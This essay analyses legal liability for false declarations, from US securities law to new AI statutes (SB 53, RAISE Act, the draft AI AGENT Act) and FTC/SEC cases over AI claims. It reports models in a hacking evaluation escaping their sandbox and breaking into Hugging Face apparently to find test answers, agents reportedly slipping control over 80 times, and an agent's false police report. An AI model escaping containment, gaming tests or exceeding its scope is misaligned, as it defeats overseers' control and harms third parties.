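When nobody checks a declaration in advance, its accuracy depends largely on what the speaker would lose by making a false one. Researchers have studied this most closely in securities markets. An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first describe its business, finances and risks in a registration statement filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. SEC staff may question a draft, but the agency does not vouch for the statement's accuracy. If the description is false, investors who lost money can sue the company.

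This system of liability for misstatements dates from 1933. Legislators and judges have since changed the rules on known dates, often for only some companies, and share prices show how investors responded. Researchers have no comparable record of rule changes and responses for agent cards.

Suppose the company selling the invoice agent has no other product and is about to list its shares. In its registration statement, the company declares that the agent "schedules only payments under $500". Customers buy the agent for that limit, so this scope declaration is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would think it important.

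### Two rules with different standards of fault

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code) covers only registration statements. Investors can sue if a registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or if it omits a material fact that the law required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading.

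Investors do not have to show that the company knew the statement was false. The Act makes the company strictly liable, however careful it was. Directors, underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) and others are liable for negligence unless they prove that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement.

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, applies to any statement made in connection with buying or selling a security, including a press release or a remark on a conference call. It prohibits false statements of material fact and half-truths, which omit a material fact "necessary in order to make the statements made" not misleading (FindLaw, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*). Investors who sue must prove that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless. Since 1995, they have also had to set out facts supporting a "strong inference" of that state of mind,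 normally before they can demand the company's internal documents.

| | Section 11 | Private suits under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement | Any statement connected with a purchase or sale of securities |
| Who can sue | Buyers of shares issued under that registration statement | People who bought or sold the securities |
| Who can be liable | The company, signatories, directors, underwriters and named experts | Mainly whoever made the statement |
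| Fault | Irrelevant for the company; the others must prove reasonable care | Investors must prove intent or recklessness |
| Reliance on the statement | Investors usually need not prove it | Investors must prove it, though courts presume it for widely traded shares |
| Cause of the loss | The defendant must show that something else caused it | Investors must show that the falsehood caused it |
| Time limit | One year from discovery, and three from the offering | Two years from discovery, and five from the violation |

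Suppose investors paid the offering price of $20 a share. News then emerges that the agent has been scheduling payments of several thousand dollars, and the shares are worth $12 when the investors sue. Under Section 11 they can claim $8 a share, or $5 if the company proves that a general market decline caused $3 of the fall. An investor who later paid $25 could claim no more, because the Act ignores any part of the purchase price above the offering price.

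If the company had tested the agent on 300 invoices and seen no violations, it would still owe this money under Section 11 but almost certainly nothing under Rule 10b-5. If it had never tested the agent, it might also owe nothing under Rule 10b-5, unless a court found its ignorance reckless.

Section 11 also applies to accountants, engineers and other professionals who agree to be named as having certified part of a registration statement. An outside laboratory that certified the $500 limit could have to pay investors unless it proved that it had investigated reasonably. This would give the laboratory a reason to test properly even though the company had chosen and paid it. The Act also voids any agreement by investors to give up these rights, so the company cannot use its contract terms to avoid liability.

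Neither rule helps a bank, customer or supplier who relied on the declaration without trading the company's shares. They would have to sue for breach of contract or fraud, or rely on consumer protection law.

### Separating disclosure from liability

Several well-known studies suggest that investors value securities laws, but they do not clearly separate the benefit of requiring companies to disclose information from the benefit of penalising them when they lie.

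*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) examines a law that extended disclosure duties to large companies whose shares traded between dealers instead of on an exchange. It compares them with exchange-listed companies, which had already had these duties for three decades. From the time the law was proposed until it took effect, shares in the most affected companies returned 11.5 to 22.1 percentage points more than shares in unaffected listed companies, after adjusting for company size and valuation. These companies' shares also rose about 3.5% more than expected in the weeks around their announcements that they had begun to comply.

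Rule 10b-5 already applied to these companies, so the law mainly changed what they had to disclose. But it also subjected them to rules on shareholder votes and insiders' short-term trading profits, and investors had more statements to sue over with each new report. Greenstone and colleagues could not tell how much of the shareholders' gain came at insiders' expense.

In *What Works in Securities Laws?*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006) measured liability by asking one lawyer in each of 49 countries how the law treated a company selling new shares in December 2000. A country scored 1 if investors only had to show that the prospectus, the document that describes the shares to buyers, was misleading. It scored two-thirds if they also had to prove that they had relied on it or that it had caused their loss, and one-third if they had to prove negligence. It scored 0 if they had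 to prove intent or gross negligence, or could not recover their losses. The researchers averaged these scores across companies and their directors, the firms that distribute the shares, and accountants. The United States scored 1 and Germany 0.

Countries where investors could recover losses more easily had larger stock markets. A difference in liability as large as that between Denmark and the United States was associated with outside shareholdings larger by 23% of GDP and with 28% more listed companies per person. A comparable difference in disclosure requirements was associated with outside shareholdings larger by 27% of GDP and with 52% more listed companies per person. Stronger powers for regulators showed no consistent benefit.

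Liability looked weaker when La Porta and colleagues entered all three kinds of law in the same calculation. Disclosure requirements then predicted all seven of their measures of market development, while liability predicted three. Their effects are hard to separate because countries that demand more disclosure also tend to make suing easier (a correlation of 0.55).

Large markets might also lead governments to adopt such laws, rather than result from them. La Porta and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the origin of each country's legal system, which is much older than its current stock market. But that gave them a single source of variation for several laws, so they had to merge disclosure, liability and shareholders' rights into one measure. The result is evidence for the three together and cannot isolate the effect of liability.

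Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*, thought the earlier study had measured regulators badly because it scored their formal powers, and a regulator with wide powers but no money can do little. France, for example, scored well above average on powers, but its regulator's budget relative to GDP was about a third of the average. Jackson and Roe instead used staff per million people and budget relative to GDP. Canada had almost 39 securities staff per million people and Spain just over eight.

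Measured this way, public enforcement was strongly linked to market development. In the main sample, staffing was a statistically significant predictor in 19 of 20 calculations. A one-standard-deviation increase in an average country's enforcement budget was associated with nearly twice the stock market value, while the same increase in disclosure requirements was associated with less than 20% more. Liability rules rarely had a significant effect, and when they did, it was usually negative.

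These results depend partly on a few unusual countries, such as Hong Kong, which has a large market and a well-funded regulator. When Jackson and Roe reduced the influence of such cases, regulators' resources remained significant in 71% of the full calculations by one method and 50% by another, while liability still did poorly. They could not rule out that rich markets pay for large regulators, and they expected that markets and regulators each affect the other.

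Howell Jackson and Jeffery Zhang write in *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) that later research with better data has established that enforcement affects markets. Jackson is defending his own earlier conclusion, but the new evidence includes studies of individual SEC actions, which avoid many of the problems of comparing whole countries.

Liability may do so little because, as Jackson and Roe point out, the people who mislead investors usually do not pay. The company pays, so the cost falls on its current shareholders, many of whom did nothing wrong and may have lost money too. Lawyers on both sides take large fees. An index of legal rules measures how easily investors can win, but not whether the person who wrote the false statement risks any penalty.

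*Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2016) used a better method to establish causes. European Union member states put two directives, on market abuse and on companies' reporting, into national law at different times for reasons such as parliamentary procedure, so the study could compare countries that had adopted a directive with those that had not yet done so. Shares became easier to trade after adoption, mostly in countries that implemented the directives strictly and already had strong regulation.

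Countries with weaker regulation did not catch up. In an earlier summary, *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, Leuz (2011) suggested that whatever had held back their enforcement before probably still did. He also noted that the study did not measure the directives' costs. The directives changed disclosure duties and public enforcement, so the study provides little evidence on private lawsuits. Its results suggest that a law on agent declarations would achieve most where a capable regulator already exists.

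### Whether companies say more or less when lawsuits are likely

Courts have sometimes changed the risk of a lawsuit without changing what companies must disclose, which comes closer to isolating the effect of liability. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that investors who buy shares on foreign exchanges cannot sue for securities fraud under American law. The ruling left the definition of fraud unchanged, but it greatly reduced the number of investors who could sue foreign companies with shares trading both in the United States and abroad.

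Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues (2019), in *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that these companies then voluntarily disclosed less news, both good and bad. Another study looked at their environmental, social and governance reports, which are largely voluntary, and found that they used more optimistic words relative to pessimistic ones after the ruling, according to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*. This is consistent with companies exaggerating more when they face less liability for it, though a word count cannot show whether the reports became less accurate.

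Two legal changes in the United States that lowered the risk of lawsuits had a similar effect. Houston and colleagues (2019) found that the affected companies issued fewer earnings forecasts after each change, according to the American Accounting Association. The first came in 1999, when the federal appeals court for the western states began to require investors to show that a company had been "deliberately reckless", while ordinary recklessness was enough elsewhere, as Plausibly Exogenous' *Litigation Risk* (2024) explains. The second was a 2001 change to Nevada's corporate law.

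A common explanation is that silence can also lead to a lawsuit. Managers who know that profits will be poor may announce it early, because if they wait, investors who buy shares in the meantime will say the company misled them. If lawsuits become less likely, managers have less reason to announce bad news early.

Other studies found the opposite. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology companies issued more forecasts after Congress gave forecasts special protection in 1995. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) studied state laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf, and found that companies then disclosed more. Baginski, Hassell and Kimbrough (2002) compared American companies with Canadian ones, which faced fewer lawsuits. The Canadian companies issued forecasts more often, and their annual forecasts were more precise and looked further ahead,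 as theory predicts.

These results may conflict partly because the legal changes affected different kinds of lawsuit. The 1995 law protected forecasts, which made them safer to publish, but it did little for companies that hid bad news. Morrison removed the threat of suits over both. This difference doesn't explain every result, and the studies also cover different countries, periods and kinds of statement. For agent declarations, it suggests that penalizing only false statements will encourage silence, whereas penalizing missing information as well gives operators a reason to speak.

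Companies that disclose more can also fare worse when sued. *Disclosure and the outcome of securities litigation* found that a judge is more likely to let a case proceed when the company issued more press releases during the period in dispute. Investors have to identify particular misleading statements, and a company that says more gives them more statements to challenge. *The Risks of Disclosure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) warns that this may make companies reluctant to release information. An operator that publishes a detailed card for every version of its agent would take the same risk, while a competitor with a one-line card would give a court very little to examine.

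### Four doctrines that decide which declarations count

The wording of the invoice agent's declaration would largely determine whether investors could sue over it. Four legal doctrines matter most, and three of them favour companies that avoid plain statements of present fact.

Courts dismiss claims based on vague praise, which they call puffery, on the theory that no reasonable investor relies on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a health insurer had said it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements". The regulator of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, later found serious failures and temporarily barred the company from enrolling new Medicare customers. A federal appeals court still ruled for the company because the statements were too generic for investors to rely on.

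The invoice agent's seller would probably have the same protection if it claimed "industry-leading payment controls", but "schedules only payments under $500" is specific enough to be false. The doctrine rests on the assumption that readers ignore empty praise, but the AI models in Wang's experiments with tool descriptions did not ignore it. A court that applied the investor standard to an agent card could therefore excuse the words that had attracted other agents.

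The safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which Congress created in 1995, protects companies from private lawsuits over their forecasts and plans. A company is protected if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors cannot prove that it knew the statement was false. The safe harbour does not bind the SEC. It also does not cover initial public offerings, so the invoice agent's seller could not use it for its first registration statement, but could use it for later annual reports.

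The safe harbour covers "Next year's version will refuse larger payments" but not "The agent schedules only payments under $500", which describes the present. It probably also covers "we intend the agent for small supplier bills", because the law expressly includes management's plans for products. The law therefore gives further protection to intended-use statements, which are already the hardest kind to disprove.

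Warnings have to be specific. "Software may contain errors" would probably not be enough, but "the agent may split a large bill into several payments" might be. If the agent has already done this, describing it only as a possibility can mislead. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue over reports that treated security failures as a future risk when the company allegedly already knew of a serious one.

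Companies can also present a claim as an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, even under Section 11.

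The Court left investors two ways to sue over a sincere opinion. First, the opinion may contain a false statement of fact. For example, "we believe our agent is the safest because the bank blocks every payment of $500 or more" includes a claim about the bank that an investor can check. Second, an opinion can mislead if the speaker omits facts about how it was formed, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. The Court's example was a company that declares its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer.

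A seller that says "We believe our agent stays under $500" would thus be safe if it had tested the agent carefully and reported the results fairly. The statement could be misleading if the seller had run no tests or if its engineers had warned that the limit did not work. A knowledge-based standard gives companies an incentive to stay ignorant. *Omnicare* weakens that incentive because a reader may assume that a stated belief has some basis. But investors still need to identify the missing facts, which are usually inside the company.

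In *Macquarie* (2024), a company that owned terminals storing a high-sulphur fuel oil did not discuss how an upcoming international restriction on the use of such fuel in shipping could affect its business. When it later reported that customers had booked less storage, its shares fell by about 41%. Investors argued that SEC regulations had required the company to disclose the risk. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, even if they were right, pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that prohibits misleading statements, because an omission violates that part only if it makes a statement misleading.

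Investors could not sue under that part of the rule if the invoice agent's seller said nothing about payment limits. But if the seller said "no single payment exceeds $500" while knowing that the agent routinely paid $1,900 bills in four parts, it would have told a half-truth. Section 11 is stricter because it also covers omitted facts that the law required the company to state. A registry could similarly require operators to state a payment limit and treat a blank field as a violation. Without that requirement, operators would be safest leaving the field blank.

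### When liability binds

Liability is most likely to change what a speaker does when the claim is specific, the speaker is identifiable and has assets, records can show that the claim is false, someone has a reason to enforce the law, and the loss is measurable. Most operators of AI agents do not meet all five conditions. Listed companies often do, which is partly why lawyers have been able to use securities law against false claims about AI.

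A specific claim is the condition that operators control most easily, and the doctrines above show how they can avoid making one. Required fields in scope statements would leave operators less room for opinion or praise, as accounting rules do for companies reporting profits.

A Dutch case that La Porta and colleagues describe shows why the speaker's assets matter. In 1987 and 1988, the bank ABN Amro sold bonds guaranteed by Co-op AG, a German company. The prospectus followed the rules on annual accounts, which let it omit 214 affiliated companies with debts of 1.5 billion Deutschmarks. Investors bought the bonds, although in Grossman's and Milgrom's models they would have assumed the worst about what was missing. When newspapers reported Co-op's troubles, the bonds collapsed.

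The issuer was bankrupt, so the creditors sued the bank, ABN Amro. The bank replied that even the accountants had not discovered the problem in time. The Dutch courts still held the bank liable because it should have investigated independently instead of relying on the issuer's information. When an agent's operator is too small to pay, a law could similarly make a marketplace share liability for the scope declarations it publishes. The marketplace would then have a reason to check the declarations, and probably to refuse some small operators.

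Insurance is another source of money, but it can attract weak claims. A study described in *The Cost of Disclosure Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) estimated that if American companies had been required to publish what they pay to insure their directors and officers, the number of meritless lawsuits would have risen by the equivalent of 12% to 19% of all securities class actions in the period. A registry could avoid some of these claims by confirming that an operator is insured without publishing the details.

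It can also be unclear who made a statement. In *Janus* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it under Rule 10b-5. Someone who knowingly spreads another person's lie can also be liable. An agent card may combine a tool author's description, a permission list that the platform generated and a sentence from the operator. Unless one of them signs the whole card, each can say that another wrote the false part.

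Listed companies keep audited accounts, and a later correction to those accounts is strong evidence that the originals were wrong. The nearest equivalent for the invoice agent is the bank's record of its payments. There is no such record for checking a claim that the agent "reads only the files it needs" unless somebody logs which files it opens and decides which ones it needed.

*The road not taken* compared SEC enforcement actions over false accounts with investors' class actions. The SEC's cases involved larger amounts of misreporting over longer periods, but the class actions produced larger settlements. Private plaintiffs appeared to sue where it paid best. A lawyer who can combine the losses of thousands of shareholders has good reason to sue, but nobody has much reason to sue over one supplier's $1,900 loss. False agent declarations would therefore mostly go unpunished without a funded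 regulator or a reward for insiders who report them.

Loss may be the hardest condition to meet. Section 11 can provide a formula for damages because shares have a price before and after the truth comes out, but agent declarations have no market price. A bank that relied on the $500 limit and lost $5,000 to a fraudster can put a figure on its loss. A customer that chose the agent for its limit would struggle to do so if it discovered, before any bad payment occurred, that the limit did not exist. As with Grossman's warranties, the contract could fix an amount in advance, such as $1,000 for each payment above the limit.

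## AI law: penalties for false statements about AI systems

Securities law protects only people who trade a company's securities, but newer laws penalise false statements about AI systems regardless of who relies on them. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has drafted a federal bill covering agents that act on consumers' behalf. Regulators can also use older bans on deceptive business practices, which they have so far used far more often than the newer laws.

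### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue are "large" frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the full text of SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

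The framework must cover ten topics, such as how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, when it uses outside assessors, and how it manages models it runs internally, including any that get around its oversight. The law lets the developer choose its own answers, but once it publishes them, it has a legal duty to follow them.

SB 53 also requires something close to a scope declaration. When a frontier developer of any size releases a new model, it must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved.

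| What SB 53 requires | Who must comply | Exception for good faith and reasonableness? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a model's intended uses and general restrictions | All frontier developers | No |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | No |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Make no such statement about following the framework | Large developers | Yes |

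The ban on false statements therefore works much like negligence, while the duty to follow the framework is closer to strict liability. A developer that breaks its own framework by accident can owe a penalty even if everything it said was honest. This gives developers an incentive to be vague, as strict liability did for the invoice agent's operator, because a promise to "review risks as appropriate" is very hard to break.

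The ban covers a false statement about a model's intended uses only if the statement concerns catastrophic risk or the framework. SB 53 does not apply at all to the company with the invoice agent, even if it lies about its $500 limit, because the company builds on somebody else's model.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for them. The section covers only large developers, so it sets no penalty for a smaller developer that makes a false statement. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

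A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the $1 million maximum penalty for one violation. With a 10% chance of detection and punishment, the expected penalty is at most $100,000, or under two hours' revenue. Releasing a model a week before a competitor could easily be worth more. However, the attorney general might count several violations, and a public finding that a developer lied about safety could cost it more in lost customers than in penalties.

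A developer can also change its promises, and even drop a limit that has become inconvenient, as long as it does so openly. It must review its framework every year, and within 30 days of a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification. It may redact the published text to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must keep the full version for five years, which preserves evidence for a later investigation.

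*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the objection that companies may stop talking about catastrophic risk because any statement about it could turn out to be "materially false or misleading". SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish frameworks and risk summaries. But it does not require interviews, blog posts or early warnings from staff, and a cautious legal department could well discourage them. The good-faith exception should reduce that effect, though a company might still prefer to avoid having to prove in court that a remark was reasonable.

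### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has also opened a register of large developers, which the state can use to identify whom to hold responsible but not to check whether their frameworks are true.

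Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes this in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, which outsiders cannot tell from reading the framework.

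How much the audits achieve will depend on details like those that mattered in Gujarat. If developers choose and pay their auditors and nobody repeats the auditors' work, the auditors will have reason to be lenient. A company with a vague framework will also pass easily, because the framework contains little that the company could clearly break. A yearly audit will often come months after the release of a model it covers.

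### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Somebody first accused a company of breaking SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI uses that category for models it thinks could help people do serious damage through hacking.

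Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not following this framework. The framework calls for special safeguards against misalignment in models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

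OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

The two readings lead to the same result for most models. Under both, a model with low cybersecurity risk needs no extra safeguards, and a model with high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy needs them. The readings differ only for a model with high risk but no long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex.

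Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. The company said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in its tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

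Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the current plan and does not lie about it.

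A court would probably have had to decide what the framework meant before deciding whether OpenAI had broken it. In contract disputes, judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such instruction, although the developer writes the framework. It is also unclear whether the safety report only explained the framework, leaving it unchanged, or narrowed it. If the report narrowed the framework, OpenAI needed to publish a modified version with a justification within 30 days.

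The invoice agent's operator could easily create the same problem. Suppose the operator declares that the agent "asks a person about large, unusual payments". If the agent then pays a $9,000 rent bill without asking, the operator can say that the bill was large but not unusual.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, it had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the allegation remains unresolved. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, so the Midas Project cannot take the allegation to court under that law.

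### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI nine months later, over a different incident and mainly under older laws. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service that connected their test environment to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Their instructions were to hack, but not to attack another company.

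SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. According to KQED, the law's reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The Assembly's analysis shows that late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in and, in August, asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

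California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed the company at the end of that month, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

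Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's statements about its models. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that the company violated its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

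OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The state may have chosen the Unfair Competition Law because SB 53 is narrow. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). A misleading statement can violate it even if the statement doesn't concern catastrophic risk, and the state does not have to prove intent to deceive. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but a statement that reaches many people can count as many violations. Bonta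 also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to Boone.

Private groups that have lost money or property can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. In November, four advocacy groups used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at several companies, including an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. It seeks court orders but no damages.

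Other states have similar laws. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over its claims about ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites a page on parental controls and begins with "Not so." Boone counts at least eight states with suits over ChatGPT's effects on children and its dangerous advice to adults. These suits are about a chatbot's conversations, unlike California's, which is about agents that left the environment where their developer had said it could contain them.

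### The AI AGENT Act

Unlike SB 53, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) deals directly with agents. It would give users of large online platforms, defined as those with more than 50 million American customers in a month, the right to appoint an agent to act for them, for example by shopping or managing their accounts. The text is a discussion draft without a bill number, so it has no legal force, and several details could change.

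Suppose a household version of the invoice agent pays families' bills through a large bank, and its provider declares that it "schedules only payments under $500". The provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, before the agent could use the bank's interface. The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation under standard terms. The FTC or a certification body it recognises would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration.

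The draft requires registration before access but does not clearly require a completed evaluation. The agent could apparently operate for almost six months on the basis of its provider's statements alone. If 10,000 families each used it for 20 bills a month, it would schedule about 1.2 million payments in that time.

A certification body would have to publish standards at least as demanding as the Act's duties and reassess agents periodically. Under a rebuttable presumption, the FTC would assume that a certified agent complies, but anyone with contrary evidence could challenge that assumption. The FTC could not recognise a body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. A body with 20 clients paying equal fees would pass this test even if all its income came from companies it certifies, so it could still compete for clients by being lenient.

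| Part of the draft | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Registration by self-attestation | The provider's word |
| Evaluation within 180 days | The judgment of the FTC or a certifier, on evidence that the draft does not specify |
| Certification | The certifier's assessments, which others can rebut |
| Following the user's directions and reasonable expectations | A duty, whatever the provider declares |
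| Acting with the care of an ordinarily prudent person | A duty, whatever the provider declares |
| Keeping user data out of advertising, profiling and sales | A duty, whatever the provider declares |
| Keeping real-time records and showing them to the user on request | A duty, whatever the provider declares |
| Getting specific permission before passing authority to another company's agent | A duty, whatever the provider declares |

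No contract, terms of service or user consent could waive these duties. A provider could not avoid them by declaring that its agent "assists with household payments" and "may make mistakes". If a family told the agent to pay nothing above $500 and it paid $5,000, it would have ignored their directions, regardless of the wording of its registration. Vague wording would therefore protect a provider much less than it does under a law that penalises only false statements.

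However, the duties protect the agent's user, not other people the agent affects. They would do little for the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list because of someone else's assistant. The draft leaves such harms for later. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office, the FTC would work with other agencies on proposals to prevent agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes from harming businesses and the government.

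The FTC could deregister a provider whose agent had violated the duties, and the agent would then lose access to the large platforms. The number of violations required is less clear. One clause refers to an agent that "has violated" the duties, while another holds the provider responsible for "a pattern or practice of violations". The summary from Warner's office refers to repeat violations. A false registration is not a listed ground for deregistration, but the FTC could probably treat one as deceptive under existing law.

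Violations would also count as breaches of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence under its general ban on deception, but it can seek more than $50,000 per violation for a knowing breach of a rule. The draft counts each affected user separately, so a breach that affected 1,000 families could in theory cost more than $50 million. A small provider could never pay that much, so losing access would probably matter more to it than the penalty.

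### Federal cases over claims about AI

The FTC and the SEC already pursue companies that make false claims about AI. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, but it does not have to prove intent. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, a requirement called substantiation.

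Under a knowledge-based standard, operators can benefit from not knowing whether their claims are true. A substantiation requirement removes much of that benefit, because advertising the invoice agent's $500 limit without evidence is itself deceptive. The evidence must also fit the claim, so 300 test runs without a violation would be weak support for saying that the agent "never" exceeds the limit.

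The SEC brings its cases under securities and investment-adviser laws, so they cover claims made to investors and advisory clients. Six of the best-known cases from the two agencies follow.

| Company and agency | Claim | What the agency alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (FTC) | Its chatbot was a "robot lawyer" that could replace human ones | The company had not tested whether the output matched a lawyer's work | $193,000 and notices to past subscribers |
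| Workado (FTC) | Its detector identified AI-written text with 98% accuracy | An independent test found 53% on general text | An order to stop and keep evidence for future claims; no payment |
| Air AI (FTC) | Its software could replace sales staff, and buyers could earn large sums or get refunds | The software and earnings fell short, and refunds often did not come | FTC lawsuit in August 2025, seeking money for customers |
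| Delphia (SEC) | It used clients' data and AI to choose investments | It had not used their data in this way | $225,000 |
| Nate (SEC and federal prosecutors) | Its app completed online purchases with AI | Contract workers completed them by hand | Fraud charges against the founder in April 2025 |
| Presto Automation (SEC) | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | Most orders needed human help | An order in January 2025, with no penalty |

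The proof usually came from comparing a specific claim with a test or a company record. Workado published a percentage that others could check. Nate's founder raised more than $42 million, and prosecutors say the app's true automation rate was effectively zero. Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it was not using client data as it claimed, but kept making similar claims. Examiners with access to a company's records had an advantage over people who saw only its advertising.

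The penalties were mostly small. Presto paid nothing, partly because it had cooperated and was in poor financial condition. The judgment-proof problem applies here too, since a company that exaggerates its product to stay in business may have little money left when a regulator seeks a penalty. Charging the founder, as in the Nate case, partly avoids this problem because founders cannot escape prosecution by letting their companies fail.

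All six cases involve exaggerated performance, and none involves an agent that could do more than its maker said or that went beyond its declared scope. Customers who pay for a lawyer and get a poor chatbot know something is wrong and have a reason to complain. But if the household agent's login also opens a family's savings account, the problem may go unnoticed until money disappears. The FTC's and SEC's record is therefore better evidence about capability claims than about permission claims and commitments.

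Two older cases more closely resemble a system exceeding its declared scope. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, told users that its app would not apply facial recognition unless they turned it on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off. In 2021, the company agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. This remedy deprives a company of what it built, even when the FTC cannot fine it.

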